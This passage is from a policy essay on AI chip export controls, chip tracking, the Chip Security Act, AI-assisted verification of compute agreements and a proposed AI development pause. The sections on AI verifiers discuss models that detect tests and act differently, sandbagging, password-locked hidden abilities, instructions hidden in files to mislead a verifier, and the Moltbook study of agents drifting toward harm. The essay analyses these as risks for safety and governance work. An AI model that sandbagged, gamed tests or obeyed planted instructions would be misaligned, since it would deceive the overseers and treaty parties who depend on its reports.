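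*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) uses customs records as a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the price per chip in the Supermicro case, the gap would equal about 100,000 chips. Customs records can disagree for innocent reasons, but Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, used other data to trace restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese users through Southeast Asia and through purchases by universities.

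When the United States banned H20 sales in April 2025, Chinese buyers often turned first to smuggled Nvidia chips, and more than $1 billion worth reached China in about three months. Demand for smuggled chips then seemed to fall when the ban ended. These chips may cost 50% more than the manufacturer's price, or even double, so many Chinese buyers evidently still think Nvidia's hardware is worth the premium.

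If location checks made smuggling much harder, some of these buyers would go without chips and others would turn to Huawei. Replacing all the chips smuggled by the end of 2025 would take about three-quarters of Huawei's output for 2026. Better enforcement could therefore reduce the computing power available to China in the short run but strengthen Huawei, a supplier the controls don't cover.

### Can a dominant supplier make tracking standard?

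Nvidia began to test this in late 2026. On 30 November it made its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, compulsory outside the United States for neoclouds, newer cloud companies that buy AI chips and rent them out (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It had introduced the software a year earlier as an optional tool. Nvidia also announced a compliance chief who will report to its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and to the board (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*).

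Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, reports that besides tracking, Nvidia now requires foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, which one customer said would "definitely hurt business". Neoclouds must also give Nvidia lists of their own customers before it allocates them any chips, according to Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*.

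Customers put up with this because demand for the chips exceeds supply, and anyone who refuses can lose their place in the queue. That supports the claim that a dominant supplier can impose controls. It also suggests that the supplier could lose this power if supply caught up with demand, or if Chinese makers had enough chips to export in volume, because a neocloud could then threaten to buy elsewhere.

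The experiment is also small so far. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), while Nvidia sold about 4.5 million in 2025. Nvidia could withdraw its tracking rule as quickly as it introduced it, unless a law required every American supplier to track its chips.

### The Chip Security Act

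The Chip Security Act, as Senator Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would have required advanced AI chips to carry a "chip security mechanism" before export, and exporters to report evidence of diversion or tampering. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* raised the question at the time of whether such measures would preserve global trust in American technology. If they didn't, buyers might turn to chips without the controls, which could erode the safeguard.

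The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a slower version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the two versions.

| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Basic security mechanism on exported chips | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Reports of diversion or tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
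| Government assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Stronger mechanisms, if judged appropriate | Compulsory | Optional, up to two years after the assessment |

If the committee's version became law in December 2026, stronger mechanisms might not be compulsory until the end of 2030, if ever. Even the first delay matters, because chips exported in the meantime would not be required to carry any control. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of newly sold AI chips grows about 2.5 times a year. At that rate, it would grow only about 1.6 times in the original 180 days.

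The committee's version also leaves the method open, so the Commerce Department could accept signals from the chip or periodic inspections of the buyer's site. Rehman objects that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence. But inspections add nothing to the chip, so they might frighten foreign buyers less.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which doubts that tracking is feasible, came out against the bill in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia, one of the association's members, had privately said tracking is feasible. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Nvidia's representatives never put this in writing, and the company didn't respond when the magazine asked for confirmation. But a few weeks later Nvidia decided to make its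 own tracking software compulsory, which makes Foster's account easier to believe.

Foster also plans to propose that advanced chips should need a licence to operate. Foreign buyers who suspect that tracking is a first step towards remote shutdown would take the proposal as confirmation.

Some companies would gain from the Act. In *The Chip Security Act* (2026), GeoComply, which sells location checks, urged Congress to pass it. The company already markets these checks to chip exporters (GeoComply, *Location verification for export controls*), so its assurances that the technology is ready deserve some caution. The same commercial interest could also help the law last, because GeoComply would have contracts to defend. Nvidia, having paid to track its own chips, might also want the law kept so that its competitors bear the same cost.

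In July 2026, lawmakers moved to attach the Act and two other chip bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support on 3 December (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the bills' supporters needed to add them to the defence bill. On 5 December the Act was close to passage but not yet law.

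The rest of the package weakens the argument that tracking would open markets, at least in China. One accompanying bill would ban sales of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips there for at least 18 months, and the other would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines. Chinese buyers would therefore face tighter limits as well as tracking. Buyers in Southeast Asia or the Gulf might still gain easier access, but only if the Commerce Department gave tracked chips faster or broader approvals. The Act's supporters hope for this but have not yet secured it.

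### What would have happened anyway

Built-in controls can't explain most of Nvidia's decline in China. Its market share fell by about 40 percentage points between 2022 and 2025, but the company announced Fleet Intelligence only in December 2025. Fear of future controls may have contributed from the summer of 2025. The rest of the decline must have other causes, chiefly the export bans and China's industrial policy.

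It is hard to tell how much the controls contributed to China's shift to domestic chips. China was developing its own AI chips years before the current boom, as Hugging Face points out, so some substitution would have happened without American restrictions. The bans then removed competitors from the market and gave Chinese companies an urgent reason to make domestic chips work. When the United States offered the H200 again, Beijing held most of the chips back. It might have done so anyway, or years of restrictions might have convinced it never to depend on American chips again. In the second case, the controls reduced their own reach in a way that loosening them later couldn't undo.

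Nvidia's new requirement for neoclouds makes the effect of tracking easier to isolate, because it applies only outside the United States. Suppose foreign neoclouds buy 5% of their chips from suppliers without tracking before the rule and 12% a year later, while American neoclouds go from 5% to 9%. The share would have risen by 7 percentage points abroad and 4 in the United States, so about 3 points of the foreign increase could be due to tracking. Researchers would need order records from both groups, broken down by supplier.

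Researchers would also need to separate the effect of tracking from that of a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, which requires overseas data centres to get a licence before renting large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Comparing foreign neoclouds that have no Chinese customers with similar American ones would remove much of that problem. Data on waiting lists and on orders that Huawei had turned away would also help, because if Huawei had no chips to spare, researchers could not otherwise tell a neocloud that wanted to switch from one that was content to stay.

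Customs data could show whether buyers were switching to Chinese chips in countries free to choose either kind. In October 2026, Epoch AI launched a tool that uses customs records to estimate how AI chip imports are divided between countries. If buyers in Malaysia or the Gulf moved towards Chinese chips soon after tracking became compulsory, and buyers in exempt countries did not, that would be strong evidence that the controls are self-eroding. If the shift happened only inside China, industrial policy would be the more likely explanation. In that case, dropping the controls would win back few Chinese buyers, and covering China's computing power would depend on persuading its government to put comparable controls in Chinese chips.

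## Can trusted AI systems keep an agreement honest?

Rival countries may never agree on a chip they both trust, so an agreement between them might need checks that work with whatever chips each side already has. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes one option, in which countries such as the United States and China could check each other's data centres by monitoring the cables, without seeing each other's secrets. An AI system that both sides trusted could check much more, but the agreement would then be only as reliable as that AI.

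### Checking a data centre without trusting its chips

Cankaya's design starts with network taps, simple devices that copy the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI chips. The host country keeps the full records. For each batch of traffic, the tap sends the inspecting country only a hash, a short string of characters computed from the data. In practice nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data, but if the host altered the data later, the hash would no longer match.

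Later, the inspectors pick some of the hashes at random. The host must put the matching records into a secure evaluation environment, a small set of sealed computers inside the data centre. These computers check the records against the hashes, repeat the recorded computation to see whether it gives the same output, and look for violations of the agreement. If they find none, they release only a confirmation. A host that can't produce matching records fails the inspection.

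Neither country has to trust the other's computers. The host, the inspecting country and a third party each choose a computer, all three computers receive the same inputs, and nothing leaves the room unless their answers agree. The two countries need to trust a few very simple parts, such as splitters made of fused glass fibre that send the same light signal to all three computers, but both can examine these parts under a microscope. Cankaya prefers this to a jointly trusted chip because nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rivals could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

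If 0.1% of the recorded computations break the rules, 3,000 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one violation (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95), however much work the data centre does. But in Cankaya's example, a fleet of 200,000 chips answers 17 billion requests a day, so 0.1% would be 17 million requests. Rarer violations take longer to catch. If one request in 100,000 broke the rules, 3,000 checks a day would have a 3% chance of finding a violation on any one day and a 95% chance over 100 days.

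The stored records could make the agreement modestly self-reinforcing. Inspectors can re-examine old records with better software, so a country that cheats this year has to hide the violation from future software too. The chance of being caught, p in the compliance condition, therefore keeps rising after the violation. This deters only a country that would still suffer from discovery years later. A government that expected a secret project to give it a decisive advantage within months might not be deterred.

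*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) proposes a similar system but would put the evaluation computers in a neutral data centre that both countries help to guard. The countries could also move some of the chips they use for ordinary AI work there. A country that left the agreement might then lose those chips, which raises L, the loss from cheating. If both sides moved more chips there each year, in step, L would keep rising. A government that planned to leave could stop moving its chips, but that would warn the other side.

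Network taps can monitor only the data centres that inspectors know about. Harack and colleagues would use satellite images and intelligence to look for undeclared ones. At a known site, the host might smuggle information past the taps by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks limiting such leaks to less than a few thousand bits a second is more realistic than eliminating them.

Inspectors would also need to tell cheating from accidents. A cosmic ray can flip a bit in a computer's memory and produce a record that doesn't match. If the inspecting country treated every mismatch as a violation, false accusations could destroy the agreement, but excusing them all would let a cheat pass off any violation as an accident. The parties would therefore have to agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch, and Cankaya leaves that procedure open.

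Cryptography might eventually replace the sealed room. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the data behind it. With current methods, proving the result of one request to a model with 13 billion parameters takes one chip about 13 minutes. Cankaya calculates that 100 of the 200,000 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day, enough to rule out violations in more than 0.028% of requests. For a model 100 times as large, the same assurance would need ten times as many chips.

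Harack and colleagues estimate that engineers could design and install new checking devices outside the chips in as little as several months, while a full system for data centres would take a few years of serious effort. New chips with built-in controls would take years just to make up a large share of the chips in use. But some of the parts Cankaya describes don't exist yet, and nobody has tested the whole system against determined attackers.

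### What an AI verifier adds

Repeating a computation can show that it happened as recorded, but not whether someone was using it to teach chemistry or to plan a chemical attack. Cankaya notes that checking whether a model is on an approved list is straightforward, but that deciding whether its answers are evidence of a forbidden use takes judgement. Human inspectors have judgement, but they would remember the host's secrets. An AI verifier, a system that the parties trust to check compliance and report only agreed facts, could read everything, give its answer and keep no memory of the rest.

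Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes how this might work. Two organisations agree on a list of questions and hire an AI auditor. The auditor reads all of one side's data, asks for anything that seems to be missing, and writes a report for both. In the report, the auditor answers the questions and states how confident it is that it saw everything and that nobody tried to mislead it. The auditor's operators then delete the data. Forethought suggests legal, financial and supply-chain audits as early uses, because the most valuable versions may need very high reliability.

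Keeping secrets safe with human inspectors would be much harder. Harack and colleagues consider banning inspectors from working for any government or leading AI company for several years or, in extreme cases, making them live in isolation. Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification* that people can inspect computer code "down to the byte" and confirm that it doesn't store or send anything it shouldn't. This argument is strong for simple software but weaker for an AI verifier, because an inspector can read every number in an AI model and still not know how the model will judge a new case.

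The parties can limit what a verifier reveals even if they don't fully understand how it works. Cankaya cites a protocol called Agentic Witnessing, in which an AI auditor reads private files and can answer only true, false, unsure or error. A precedent from nuclear inspection is CIVET, a system that analyses radiation measurements from a warhead and shows inspectors only whether it passed. But each choice among four answers can reveal up to two bits of information, so a thousand carefully chosen questions could reveal up to 2,000 bits.

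Inspectors could use the questions to spy on the host. In an example from Harack and colleagues, an inspecting country tests whether the host's AI can recognise a particular camouflage pattern, and so learns of a weakness in the host's military. The host would want to see the questions first, but it could then train its models to pass. A second program might check the secret questions, but someone would have to check that program too. Harack and colleagues suggest using assessors from neutral countries, publishing some of the checking tools and comparing tests that several countries write separately. These measures would make abuse harder but would not fully solve the problem.

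Simple versions of this technology already exist. Harack reports that the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated that organisations can inspect each other's code and run it on private data without revealing the data. This depends on hardware that supports secret computation. Harack thinks the hardware is probably good enough for commercial models but doubts it would withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. The demonstration is therefore better evidence that a regulator could check a company than that two rival powers could check each other.

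A host could also try to deceive the verifier, perhaps by hiding instructions to it in the files or by forging a whole set of records. Forethought suggests that developers start by building systems that can tell a real environment from a fake one. But the skill that helps an AI verifier avoid being fooled would also help it recognise when its makers were testing it.

Accuracy matters more as the number of checks grows, and Cankaya expects a full system to screen millions of computations a day. An AI verifier that examined a million innocent records a day and wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would raise 100 false alarms a day. Requiring a second verifier with the same error rate to agree would cut this to one every 100 days on average, if the two made their mistakes independently. Harack and colleagues apply the same reasoning to evasion. A cheat with a 20% chance of getting past one check and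 a 5% chance of getting past another has a 1% chance of getting past both, if the checks have unrelated weaknesses.

### Treaties that AI systems would enforce

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. It concludes that an institution run by AGI could probably pursue a fixed goal, such as enforcing a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, for millions of years.

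Forethought has applied the idea to treaties between countries. Each country would build all its law-enforcement and military AI systems to uphold the treaty. A government that wanted to cheat would then need help from systems designed to refuse. These systems could stop a violation, whereas a verifier only raises the chance of detecting one.

Such a system would still have to learn about a changing world, and learning might gradually change its goals. To guard against this, Finnveden and colleagues propose that the institution store identical copies in many places and use error-correcting codes to keep the data intact. It would often reset working systems to a state it had thoroughly tested. For a difficult decision, it could explain the case to a fresh copy of the original system. It could also have many copies judge the same question and follow the majority.

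Majority voting works well against random mistakes. If each of 11 copies independently gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, at least six of them will be wrong about 0.03% of the time. But copies of one system have the same training and may have the same flaws. If there is a 5% chance of a shared flaw that makes them all wrong, the chance of a wrong majority rises to about 5%, and using 1,001 copies instead of 11 wouldn't bring it below that. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that voting can remove drift that is "effectively random".

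Using verifiers with different designs helps more than adding copies of the same one. Suppose three developers each build a verifier, each design has a 5% chance of a serious flaw, and the flaws are unrelated. The chance that at least two designs are flawed is about 0.7%. Cankaya's stricter rule requires all three computers to agree, so a false verdict would get through only if all three designs were flawed in the same direction, which has at most a 1 in 8,000 chance. But there would be about a 14% chance that one or two designs were flawed, which could leave the system deadlocked. These figures are probably optimistic, since developers often use similar data and methods and so may make similar mistakes.

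All of this assumes that people have solved alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. If the original system has the wrong goals, resetting it restores those goals and copying it spreads them. Finnveden and colleagues think the problem is probably solvable with enough time and investment, partly because their institution would need to solve only a fairly easy version of it. Human-level AI would be enough, and it wouldn't have to keep up with more powerful unaligned systems, because a dominant institution could keep those out.

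Two rival countries wouldn't have a dominant institution to protect them. Unless their treaty also limited AI progress, they would have to keep approving more powerful verifiers to keep up with the systems being checked. Each country would also have to confirm that the other's enforcement systems were loyal to the treaty and not secretly loyal to the other's government. Forethought expects that this will be possible in principle if researchers learn to read an AI system's goals from its internal workings. The more completely such a treaty succeeded, the harder it might be to correct if its rules were wrong.

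Testing has limits too. Finnveden and colleagues assume that the testers are at least as capable as the system they test, and so can spot any clue that would reveal the test. Even so, a system could behave well until it saw something its testers couldn't produce, such as the solution to a mathematical problem too hard for them. More simply, a developer could train a model to hide its abilities until someone enters a password, as Harack and colleagues describe. Finnveden and colleagues also acknowledge that constant resetting and testing might wrong the AI systems themselves if they have interests that matter morally.

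### Could better verification and safer AI reinforce each other?

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) suggests that AI systems could serve as arms inspectors that both sides trust not to leak secrets. Countries might then accept agreements they would otherwise have to refuse, which might slow the race to build more powerful AI. Researchers could use the extra time to make AI more trustworthy, which would improve the next generation of inspectors. If this worked, the agreement would be self-reinforcing, because keeping it would make the next violation easier to detect.

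Forethought argues that because AI is progressing so fast, developing a useful application a few months sooner could mean having it before the danger it is meant to counter arrives. For example, a trustworthy AI inspector would not help if it appeared a year after a country had secretly built superintelligence.

The feedback can also weaken the safeguard. If a verifier has a flaw that it can't detect, it may approve a successor with the same flaw. That successor helps to train and test the next one, and each generation adds to a record of apparent success. Suppose there is a handover every six months, and each has a 1% chance of letting through a serious flaw that nobody later corrects. The chance of going 25 years, or 50 handovers, without such a flaw is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%.

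| Chance of missing a flaw at each handover | 10 clean handovers | 20 clean handovers | 50 clean handovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| Starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each time | 94% | 92% | 91% |
| Starts at 1% and rises by a tenth each time | 85% | 56% | almost 0 |

After ten handovers, even the worsening system would have an 85% chance of a clean history, and the verifiers' reports wouldn't show any flaws they had missed. Researchers could test the verifiers by building flaws into some candidate systems and counting how many the verifiers found, just as inspectors can plant mock violations. The researchers would need to keep these test cases secret from the verifiers and out of the verifiers' training data.

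More capable AI inspectors won't necessarily miss a smaller share of violations. Cankaya leaves open whether inspectors will benefit from AI progress as much as the systems they inspect. Detection could get worse even as inspectors improve, if the inspected systems improve faster at hiding violations.

### Can tests show that an AI verifier is reliable?

Harack and colleagues think that methods for testing AI models must improve enormously before countries can depend on them in high-stakes agreements. One difficulty is that test results are useful only if a system behaves the same way outside the test, and some AI models already show signs of suspecting that they are being tested. Finnveden and colleagues call it a "red flag" if a system tries to work out whether it is being tested, presumably so that it can behave differently.

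A model can suspect a test without cheating on it. If it suspected a test everywhere, including in its real work, it might behave well everywhere, much as random inspections can deter a smuggler who never knows when they will come. The danger comes from any difference in suspicion between tests and real work. If a model suspected a test 90% of the time during tests but only 10% of the time in real work, good test results would be weak evidence of how it would behave as a treaty inspector.

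An AI system might also secretly perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Harack and colleagues count this among the open problems in testing AI models. They suggest running small experiments with a developer's training method on known data to estimate how capable a larger model trained the same way should be. If the larger model scored far below that estimate, it would be suspected of sandbagging.

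Such experiments could expose a model whose developer had trained it to hide its abilities. They would help less with a verifier that did well in every test but worked less carefully on real cases. To catch that, inspectors could hide cases with known answers among the real ones.

A hidden drop in an AI verifier's performance could undermine an agreement. Suppose a verifier that is trying its best catches 80% of violations, and a country gains 6 from cheating but loses 10 if caught. The expected loss from cheating is 8, which is more than the gain, so the country complies. If the verifier became less thorough and caught only 50%, the expected loss would fall to 5 and cheating would pay. The verifier would report fewer violations, which both countries might take as good news.

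To improve their successors, AI systems would also have to judge which safety research is worth pursuing. Good research is harder to define than a broken rule, and a short test of this judgement could mislead. On a test with 20 pairs of research proposals, someone guessing at random would have a 25% chance of choosing the better proposal in at least 12 pairs.

Voting wouldn't make up for weak judges. The majority of 11 independent judges is right about 75% of the time if each judge is right 60% of the time, but only about 37% of the time if each is right 45% of the time, which is worse than relying on a single judge.

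Reading a model's internal workings could in principle reveal hidden intentions that behavioural tests miss. Finnveden and colleagues cite a 2020 project in which OpenAI researchers worked out in great detail what a small part of a neural network, the type of program behind modern AI, was doing. People couldn't study every part of a large network that closely, but many copies of an AI system might. The countries would then have to trust those copies too. An AI-enforced treaty would be an especially hard case, because each country would have to be sure where the loyalties lay of systems that its rival had built and might have disguised.

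For now, AI seems better suited to assisting inspectors than to replacing them. Anthropic's Clio, for example, analyses how customers use the company's Claude models and shows staff only general summaries. Cankaya notes that it catches coordinated misuse, but that Anthropic deliberately does not let its findings trigger enforcement automatically. Cankaya also describes an early prototype of an AI inspector by Hausenloy and Li. In it, Claude read measurements such as a chip's power use and temperature, decided whether the chip was training a model or running one, and gave its reasons. Human inspectors can check such a judgement against a known answer, but they would find it much harder to check whether an AI system had correctly approved its own successor.

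### Do closed groups of AI systems become less safe?

If AI verifiers learned mainly from one another, their standards might drift away from those of the people they served. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes further, arguing that no group of AI systems can keep improving itself in complete isolation from outside correction and stay as safe as it began.

Wang and colleagues begin their mathematical argument with a sound principle. If no new information about human values enters the group, its total information about those values can't increase. But the total could stay the same, so to show that safety declines, they add two conditions: some safe behaviours become so rare that they drop out of the training data, and the systems gradually lose behaviours they no longer practise.

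These conditions are plausible but not inevitable. Suppose a safe response appears in one of every 1,000 outputs, and the group trains on a random sample of its own outputs. A sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no example of that response. For a sample of 10,000, the chance is less than 0.01%. Developers could also include a fixed set of rare but important examples in every round of training. The proof therefore identifies one way safety could decay, but doesn't show that it must decay this way in every closed group.

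Wang and colleagues also ran an experiment with two groups of agents based on Qwen3-8B, a small AI model. In one group, an agent wrote questions for another to learn from, and the results helped train the first agent. In the other, agents talked to one another and stored summaries of what they had learned. The researchers tested both groups over 20 rounds, using 50 harmful requests with added text designed to defeat the models' safeguards, and a separate test of truthfulness.

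In the group that learned through training, the average harmfulness of answers rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. Harmfulness rose more slowly in the group that relied on stored summaries, but truthfulness fell more steeply. The experiment had no comparison group that received outside correction, so it can't show that isolation caused the decline. Further training might have weakened the safeguards even with people involved. The starting score of 3.6 suggests that the attack worked fairly well from the beginning.

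The same paper describes conversations on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. In one, an agent invented a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism, and others joined it and began writing its doctrines. Examples like this show that agents can build on one another's inventions instead of challenging them, but they don't show how often it happens. Religious role-play is also weak evidence about how these agents would behave as inspectors.

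Finnveden and colleagues suggest that copies might discuss a difficult case before voting. A confident mistake by one copy could then spread to the rest, and 11 votes might carry little more information than one. The copies should therefore record their separate judgements before any discussion, and humans should review the case if opinions change a lot afterwards.

Wang and colleagues propose remedies that include an outside verifier to filter the training data, regular comparisons with the original model, and a return to an earlier version if the group drifts too far. The last of these overlaps with the resets that Finnveden and colleagues recommend, but a reset also erases what the verifiers have learned about new ways to cheat. To keep that knowledge, the parties could store confirmed cases of cheating outside the AI systems and retrain each fresh copy on those cases. They would then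 have to test the copy again, because retraining could introduce new flaws.

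## Can a short pause on AI development become a lasting one?

Governments might agree to pause AI development before they had verifiers they fully trusted. They would then have to keep the pause going while better chips and algorithms made it harder to police. A short pause is easier to agree on than a long one, and its chance of lasting would depend largely on whether the first months made the following months easier or harder to secure.

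### The draft agreement

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the most detailed draft agreement for a pause. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries and be the first two members of its Executive Council, each with a veto. A technical body would coordinate the monitoring.

The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to submit its code and data in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would both have to approve the run in writing, and it could use only techniques on an approved list. A separate limit of 10²³ applies to further training of existing models, since nobody can recall downloaded copies.

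Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept at a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the lower training limit and two years to reach the upper one. Each country would have 120 days to list its larger clusters and would then update the list at least every 90 days.

Governments would look for the biggest sites first, identifying clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, more than 1,000 by day 10, more than 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. The Council could cap yearly chip production to keep any country from stockpiling chips for a sudden breakout.

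The draft also restricts research into making general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, spreading training across unmonitored sites, and developing better AI chips. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

The agreement has no end date, but its members would review it every three years. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, during which it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. If it later tried to build superintelligence, it could face sanctions, sabotage or military strikes.

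Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet want such an agreement, so they propose reaching it in stages. The United States and China would start with a joint declaration and limited disclosures, then exchange confidential reports on their most powerful systems, and then test inspection methods before any binding limits took effect. These early stages would give inspectors practice but also give governments time to hide chips. An earlier version of the proposal, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises against smaller steps that only keep open the option of stopping later. It says the danger is unlikely to become much clearer before it is too late.

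Scher and colleagues believed that their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but that advances in AI could weaken it. They repeated this warning in the version they published in July 2026. They set the main training limit below the 3 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model, partly to leave a margin for better algorithms. On the historical trend, the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, so one year of progress would use up that margin.

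### How the balance shifts from year to year

In the compliance condition, a party keeps to the pause while p × L exceeds G. Running the pause should at first raise p, the chance of catching a cheat. Inspectors can compare each new register with an earlier one, and any large cluster missing from both is evidence of a violation. Inspectors also gain experience. MIRI's *Summary* of its verification research suggests that inspectors could study sample workloads at a data centre to learn which patterns of power use and network traffic come from harmless work.

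Better algorithms have the opposite effect. If a secret project needed 100,000 H100s at the start of the pause, a threefold improvement each year would cut that to about 11,000 after two years and 400 after five. After eight years it would need only 15, which is below the 16-chip limit, so nobody would have to declare them. Scher and colleagues think clusters of 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. G also rises, because a cheater needs fewer chips to get the same result.

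The table combines these effects, with L fixed at 10. The values of p and G are invented but follow the pattern just described. In the last two columns, restrictions on research slow the yearly fall in computing needs from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.3.

| Year | Chips a cheat needs | p | G | Margin (10p − G) | Chips needed with research restricted | Margin with research restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
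| 0 | 100,000 | 0.60 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 100,000 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 33,000 | 0.75 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 77,000 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 11,000 | 0.80 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 59,000 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 3,700 | 0.70 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 46,000 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 0.55 | 6.0 | −0.5 | 35,000 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 400 | 0.35 | 6.5 | −3.0 | 27,000 | 4.1 |

A pause that limits only chips gets stronger at first, while inspectors learn faster than what they are looking for shrinks. It then weakens, and by the fourth year cheating is worthwhile. If research is restricted as well, p climbs to 0.86 by year 5 and G reaches only 4.5, so the margin grows and then levels off. Restricting research can therefore keep the pause from eventually weakening, as well as providing more time.

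This is why the draft restricts both. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) explains that banning only one would let AI keep improving through the other. But sudden breakthroughs would still be a danger. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about 7 on its own. In the restricted case, a secret project would take 33 years to fit below the 16-chip limit, but one breakthrough of that size would shorten this by more than seven years at once. A completely different approach to AI might need few chips from the start.

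Scher calls verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points. A few researchers with ordinary computers are easier to miss than a data centre that uses as much electricity as a town. But the number of people to watch is fairly small. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Inspectors would interview such people, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. They would also look for unfamiliar methods in the medium-sized training runs that the agreement allows, since a new method would suggest that someone had done banned research.

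The ban might become easier to enforce as experts settled into other careers and lost touch with the field. But it might also leave some of them unemployed and willing to join a secret project. The draft cites a centre founded in 1994 that kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. A similar programme for AI researchers would give them less to gain personally from breaking the ban.

Monitoring can also encourage evasion. MIRI notes that if inspectors watch large data centres, cheats have a reason to learn how to spread training across many small ones. If they succeeded, p would fall for every later violation, and the pause would have helped create the method that defeated it. The draft bans research on such methods partly for this reason.

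Hardware growth is a separate threat to a pause, which gives the production cap a second purpose. In Gan's main example, computing power doubles every six months, and month 18.9 is the last point at which both countries would keep a pause. If computing power doubled every three months, that point would come at month 10.9. Slower growth should move it later, although a cap would also leave fewer chips for harmless uses.

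A newer proposal aims to make hardware growth reversible. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two countries make a deal in 2029 and pause development from 2035 to 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo, each country would hold kill switches for the other's new chips, or the two would build new data centres in third countries. If the deal collapsed, they could destroy the computing power added since its start. A government would then gain less by waiting for its hardware to grow before breaking the deal, but the switches wouldn't affect chips it had hidden.

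The plan puts a secret project's chance of success below 10% in its scenario. A reader commenting on AI Futures Project's blog objects that China might want to slow the United States for its own sake, and so might sign and cheat even if its secret project was likely to fail. The objection is fair, and G should include whatever a cheat gains from its rival's restraint. But the cheat would lose that gain if its rival caught it and resumed development, so the answer to the objection again depends on p.

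The draft's voting rules could also weaken the pause. The vetoes prevent either power from loosening the limits alone, but they could also block the regular tightening that the limits need. The Council would have to cut the training limit by two-thirds every year to offset a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms. The head of the technical body could lower the limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both powers accepted it. If they deadlocked, the limit would stay the same while better algorithms made it possible to train increasingly capable models within it.

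Either power could also block a surprise inspection of its own territory, because such inspections need the Council's unanimous approval. The earlier version required approval from only a majority of a 15-member council. The November draft relies more on each power's intelligence services, which may be realistic for two superpowers but would do less to reassure smaller countries.

### From ten years to forever

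A temporary arrangement can last if each period of security helps to secure a longer one. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) calls this "lock-in escape velocity". For example, the leaders of a world government might secure ten years in power, then 20, then 40, and end up ruling permanently, even though they could not have secured permanent rule at the start.

Three of these periods together last 70 years, five last 310, and ten last 10,230. The table shows the chance of getting through them if the first has a 20% chance of failure and that chance then stays the same, falls by a tenth with each period, or halves with each period.

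| Periods completed | Total years | Failure chance stays at 20% | Falls by a tenth each time | Halves each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 30 | 64% | 66% | 72% |
| 3 | 70 | 51% | 55% | 68% |
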